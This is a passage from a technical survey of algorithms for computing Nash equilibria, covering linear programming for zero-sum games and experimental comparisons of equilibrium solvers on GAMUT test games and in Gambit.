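where aᵢⱼ is the row player's payoff. Take the row player's payoffs from the running game and let the column player lose whatever the row player wins. If p is the probability of Top, the constraints are 1 + p ≥ v and 4 − 3p ≥ v. The largest possible v is 7/4, at p = 3/4. The column player solves a similar program, and together the two solutions are an equilibrium. All equilibria have the same value, so there is usually little reason to want a particular one.

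The same method works on game trees with perfect recall. Realization plans replace the mixed strategies, and the program gains one variable for the value of each of the opponent's information sets. For 13-card poker, player 1's program has 27 realization weights, 13 values for player 2's information sets, and one value for the whole game.

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but his ellipsoid method needs more arithmetic operations when the input numbers have more digits. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm in November 2026. Its number of operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints, so for a zero-sum game or game tree it doesn't grow with the precision of the payoffs.

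Paths can be long even on zero-sum games. Savani and von Stengel note that earlier results on linear programs suggest Lemke's algorithm can take exponentially many steps on these games. OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron. Huiberts explains that a simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore cannot always run in polynomial time, whatever its pivot rule. However, the smallest polyhedron that violates the conjecture has an astronomically large dimension, and versions of the method that slightly perturb the constraints do run in polynomial time.

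Zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which players take turns and always know the current state, have also become tractable. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in them.

The exception for payoff tables applies only to two-player games. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds a player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The equilibria are unchanged, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard as general two-player games.

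## What computer experiments on normal-form games show

The games that have long paths were built to have them. On the games that researchers usually study, the same program may solve one game in a fraction of a second and find nothing in half an hour on another of the same size. Experimenters also differ in whether they measure the time to the first equilibrium, the share of runs that finish, the error of the answer or the number of equilibria found. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

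### Where the test games come from

Govindan and Wilson reported some computational tests when they introduced the global Newton method in 2003. Most tests of that period drew every payoff independently from the same uniform distribution. In *Run the GAMUT* (2004), Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues objected that this procedure has probability zero of producing any of the games that economists, political scientists and computer scientists had singled out as interesting. For example, a prisoner's dilemma contains only four different numbers, each appearing once for each player, while a random two-by-two table contains eight.

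Nudelman and colleagues searched several hundred books and papers, found 122 kinds of games and wrote 35 generators that cover 71 of them. Their software, GAMUT, can generate any number of games of each of these kinds. Some describe economic situations, such as price competition between firms. Others are defined by their mathematical structure, such as graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on the actions of that player and a few neighbours, and polymatrix games.

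### Simplicial subdivision against the global Newton method

Nudelman and colleagues generated 100 games of each size from each of 22 GAMUT families. They tested Gambit's Lemke–Howson program on two-player games with 150 and 300 strategies per player. They compared Gambit's simplicial subdivision with GameTracer, Blum and Shelton's implementation of the global Newton method, on six-player games with five strategies per player and 18-player games with two strategies per player. They ran the programs on 2.4 GHz processors and stopped any run that reached 30 minutes.

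All three programs varied widely from one family to another at a fixed size. On the six-player games, simplicial subdivision won more often:

| | Simplicial subdivision | Global Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Faster of the two | 67.2% | 24.7% |
| No answer in 30 minutes | 24.7% | 36.5% |

The two running times were almost uncorrelated, and games that were easy for simplicial subdivision were often harder for the global Newton method. Neither program was faster on the remaining 8.1% of games, so at most that share timed out on both. Running the two side by side would therefore have solved at least 91.9% of the games, compared with 75.3% for simplicial subdivision alone and 63.5% for the global Newton method.

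Part of the difference comes from a step that Gambit runs before following any path and GameTracer did not include. Gambit deletes dominated strategies, which earn less than some other strategy whatever the opponents do, and repeats this until no dominated strategies remain. The deletions alone solve two of the families, the traveller's dilemma and the minimum-effort game.

With 18 players, the global Newton method timed out on most games. The matrix at each step is only slightly larger than before, since there are 36 strategies in total instead of 30, but computing its entries means summing about 80 million payoff terms instead of about 470,000. Bhat and Leyton-Brown (2004), in *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games*, considered the method practical only for roughly five to ten players with as many actions each.

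### Searching small supports first

Trying every support is infeasible in a large game, so the order of the search matters. The two-player program in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) tries supports of equal size first, starting with the smallest, so it begins with pure profiles and then moves on to pairs of strategies. Once it has chosen a support for the row player, it discards every column that some other column beats in every row of that support. It then uses a linear program to check whether the remaining candidates contain an equilibrium.

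In a random game with 300 strategies per player, once the program has chosen two rows, it discards any column for which another column gives the column player a higher payoff in both rows. On average, about six of the 300 columns remain, which leaves about 19 pairs of columns to check instead of 44,850.

Porter and colleagues compared this support-search program with Gambit's Lemke–Howson on 100 games from each of 24 GAMUT families, with 300 strategies per player, a 30-minute limit and 2.4 GHz machines. With each timeout counted as 1,800 seconds, the support search had the lower median time in every family. Lemke–Howson solved more games only in the location games family, where it solved six more out of 100. Averaged over the games each program solved, the support search was typically 10 to 100 times faster. Lemke–Howson used slower numerical software, but Porter and colleagues judged this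 handicap too small to explain the gap.

The difference grew with the size of the game. On uniformly random games, Lemke–Howson timed out on some games with 100 strategies per player and solved none with more than 600. The support search solved all 20 games at every size up to 1,000.

### Why random games are easy for a support search

About 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium, so a support search can solve most of them by checking each cell of the table, which has only 90,000 cells when each player has 300 strategies. Lemke–Howson does not check the cells. In Gambit, its path always began with the first player's first strategy, no matter how many pivots it took to reach an equilibrium from there.

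Median times make the support search look especially good. If more than half of the games in a family have a pure equilibrium, the median is the time the search takes to find one, and the harder games do not affect it.

Many games in GAMUT's families also have pure equilibria, so using them does not remove the bias. Porter and colleagues suggest checking for a pure equilibrium before starting a path-following program, but they add that this would not close the gap. In games without one, their own program often quickly finds an equilibrium with a slightly larger support.

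Path-following programs also tend to find equilibria with small supports, even though nothing in their rules favours them. In every family of games, the equilibria that Lemke–Howson found used, on average, at most ten of each player's 300 strategies. In six-player games, the equilibria that the global Newton method found used an average of 2.3 of each player's five strategies. One exception was a location game in which Lemke–Howson returned an equilibrium where each player mixes 122 strategies.

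The starting label also affects how long Lemke–Howson takes. Porter and colleagues modified the algorithm to follow the paths from all the first player's strategies in parallel, one pivot at a time, and to stop when one reached an equilibrium. This was much faster than the standard version on most families of games, but still slower than the support search. The change would not help on Savani and von Stengel's games, where every starting label leads to a long path.

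### Games in which the players' interests conflict

GAMUT's covariance games let the experimenter vary the conflict between the players. The payoffs in each cell come from a normal distribution in which any two players' payoffs have correlation ρ. At ρ = 1 all players receive the same payoff, so the cell with the highest payoff is an equilibrium. At ρ = 0 the payoffs are independent. With two players, ρ = −1 gives a zero-sum game.

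Porter and colleagues ran both two-player programs on 300 such games with 300 strategies per player. The support search went from fast to slow as ρ fell from 0 to about −0.3. Lemke–Howson slowed similarly at values of ρ about 0.3 higher, so only the support search was fast over part of the range. In a separate test with ρ = −0.9, neither program solved any games.

Pure equilibria are rare when the players' interests conflict. A random zero-sum game with 300 strategies per player has one with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁷⁷. Mixed equilibria tend to use about half of each player's strategies, and there are more supports of that size than of any other, about 9 × 10⁸⁸ per player. At exactly ρ = −1, the difficulty of finding an equilibrium comes from the methods used, because a linear program solves the game. At ρ = −0.9, the linear program no longer applies.

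A game with six players and five strategies each has 15,625 cells and 93,750 payoffs. For such games, Porter and colleagues wrote a second program, which orders supports by total size and gives less weight to balance. It passes the polynomial equations for each support to a general nonlinear solver. On 22 families of games, the program had a lower median time than both simplicial subdivision and the global Newton method, but it was not the best in every family by share of games solved or by average time on solved games.

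The ranking depends on ρ here too. The support search slowed abruptly between ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.1, while simplicial subdivision slowed more gradually, from about ρ = 0.4 downwards. The global Newton method took roughly the same time whether the players' interests agreed or conflicted. A user who expects conflict therefore has more reason to choose it than its overall results suggest.

Porter and colleagues tested uniformly random games, raising the number of strategies per player from three to eight with six players, and separately the number of players from three to eight with five strategies each. In both series, simplicial subdivision and the global Newton method solved none of the games at the two largest sizes, while the support search still solved most games.

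### Graphical games and the polymatrix start

The GAMUT experiments wrote out the full payoff table even for graphical games, so the global Newton program could not use the games' structure. Blum and colleagues tested a version that uses it. Their games had three strategies per player, with the players arranged in a ring, along both sides of a road or on a square grid. With 45 players in a ring, 1,215 numbers describe a game whose full table would have about 3 × 10²¹ cells.

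Blum and colleagues solved 20 games of each size on a 3 GHz processor and recorded the time to the first equilibrium, including time spent on failed attempts. They compared three programs: the global Newton method started from random bonuses, the same method started from the result of polymatrix iteration, and an approximate method that David Vickrey and Koller published in 2002.

The two exact programs returned equilibria with errors of at most 10⁻¹². The approximate method had average errors of about 0.01 on road and grid games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, and 0.03 on ring games, where some errors reached 0.1. On ring games the exact programs were faster than the approximate method up to 20 or 30 players. Beyond that their running time grew more steeply, but they still solved games with up to 45 players. On grids they were much faster than the approximate method at the sizes tested,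 because the computation they need per step does not depend on the width of the graph.

When the polymatrix start worked, the global Newton method finished within a second, so almost all of the time went into the iteration before it. On ring games the combination was considerably faster than the global Newton method alone. In one set of road games, the payoffs were sums of rock-paper-scissors games between neighbours. These games are already polymatrix, so one run of the pivoting algorithm solved them.

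On 18 of the larger games, the polymatrix iteration had not converged after ten restarts. Blum and colleagues left these games out of the timings for the combined method, so the timings make that method look somewhat better than it was. The global Newton method alone always found an equilibrium within ten restarts.

Across all the graphical games, 29% needed at least one restart, and those games needed 2.2 on average. The largest games sometimes needed eight or nine. Blum and colleagues attribute the restarts to numerical errors that took the program off the path. They tested for a cycle by checking whether the program entered the same support cell twice. A correct path can also do this, so some restarts may have been unnecessary.

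They also counted equilibria by running the combined method ten times on each of ten random games for each ring size. On small rings, further runs soon stopped producing new equilibria, which suggests that the method had found most of those it could reach. On large rings, the total rose almost in proportion to the number of runs, so ten runs had found only a fraction of the equilibria.

### What Gambit offers

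For two players, the GAMUT experiments used Lemke–Howson because it was Gambit's default. For three or more, Gambit has several programs. On Turocy's game with nine equilibria, the global Newton program, *gambit-gnm*, found seven, while the simplicial, polymatrix and logit programs found one each. A fifth program, *gambit-enumpoly*, solves the polynomial equations for each support and is the only one designed to find every equilibrium. It found seven, then stalled on the last support, in which all three players use both strategies, and Turocy interrupted it. The two equilibria with that support are among the global Newton program's seven, so the two programs together found all nine.

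Turocy called the logit program the best and most reliable way to find one equilibrium of a game with three or more players, and attributed this to the time he had spent implementing it carefully. By contrast, the 2023 documentation for Gambit 16.1.1 labels *gambit-gnm* and *gambit-ipa* experimental, and both still ran GameTracer 0.2, which dates from 2002. Differences between these programs may therefore reflect the quality of the code as much as the algorithms.

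The programs' answers also need interpretation. The Gambit Project's documentation shows the output of both GameTracer programs, *gambit-gnm* and *gambit-ipa*, on the payoff table of a small game tree by Reinhard Selten. The first player uses the first strategy in both. The second player mixes equally between two strategies in the *gambit-gnm* output and plays one of them with certainty in the *gambit-ipa* output. Both answers are equilibria, and so is every mixture in between, but neither program reports this. The *gambit-gnm* output also gives one strategy a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹², which is a rounding error, so that strategy is not part of the support.

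Whether the logit method finishes can depend on which version of the program runs it. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes running the method on a three-player game tree. Gambit's graphical interface hung for ten minutes, but the command-line program returned an answer after 2 minutes and 34 seconds. The paper's new exact solver could not solve this game, although it was 17.4 times faster than the logit method on a reduced version.

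### Newer solvers and what they measure

According to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), recent work consists largely of exact algorithms that do not scale to large games and approximate methods that scale but have no convergence guarantee.

*Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025) presents an exact method. Like Berg and Sandholm's exclusion method, it discards boxes of candidate solutions that cannot contain an equilibrium, and it always finds an equilibrium given enough time. It outperformed earlier methods with the same guarantee. When stopped early on mid-sized games, it was competitive with the leading approximate method and returned better solutions. It still cannot solve large games, mainly because their payoff tables are too big to write down.

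Papers on approximate solvers usually report how close the answers are to equilibrium. *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (2025) compares average errors over 100 games from each GAMUT family, with three to five players and three to five strategies each, and separately tests two-player games with two to five strategies. No method was best on every family, but the new method did particularly well on those with random payoffs. Regret matching, a learning rule that shifts probability towards strategies that would have done better in the past, mostly ended far from any equilibrium. Simplicial subdivision and the global Newton method solved most of the larger six-player games of 2004 within half an hour. For the smaller games tested here, a lower average error than another approximate method is therefore a weak reason to use an approximate method instead of an exact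 one.

*The Right Solver at the Right Time* (2026) measures error by the Nash gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. In the game of Top, Bottom, Left and Right, each player could gain 0.5 by deviating from uniform play, so the gap is 1. Doubling all the payoffs would double the gap, so to make games comparable, the paper subtracts each player's mean payoff and divides both tables by the largest remaining entry. Here that entry is 2.5, which reduces the gap to 0.4.

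That paper trains a program to choose which of several iterative solvers to run next. It scores the gap throughout the run, not only at the end, so a solver that improves quickly and then stalls can be useful early on. Its comparison also includes failed runs, unlike Blum and colleagues' timings for the polymatrix start.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tests much larger games, with three to five players and 20 to 100 strategies each. Its programs start from a small part of the game and repeatedly add each player's best response to the current mixture. The paper compares six rules for choosing this mixture on 1,000 random games, measuring after each round how much players could still gain by changing strategy. None of the six is a path-following method, and the paper omits the linear program for two-player zero-sum games because it does not extend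 to three players. The payoffs are uniformly or normally distributed. If they are also independent, checking the payoff table for pure equilibria would solve most of these games.
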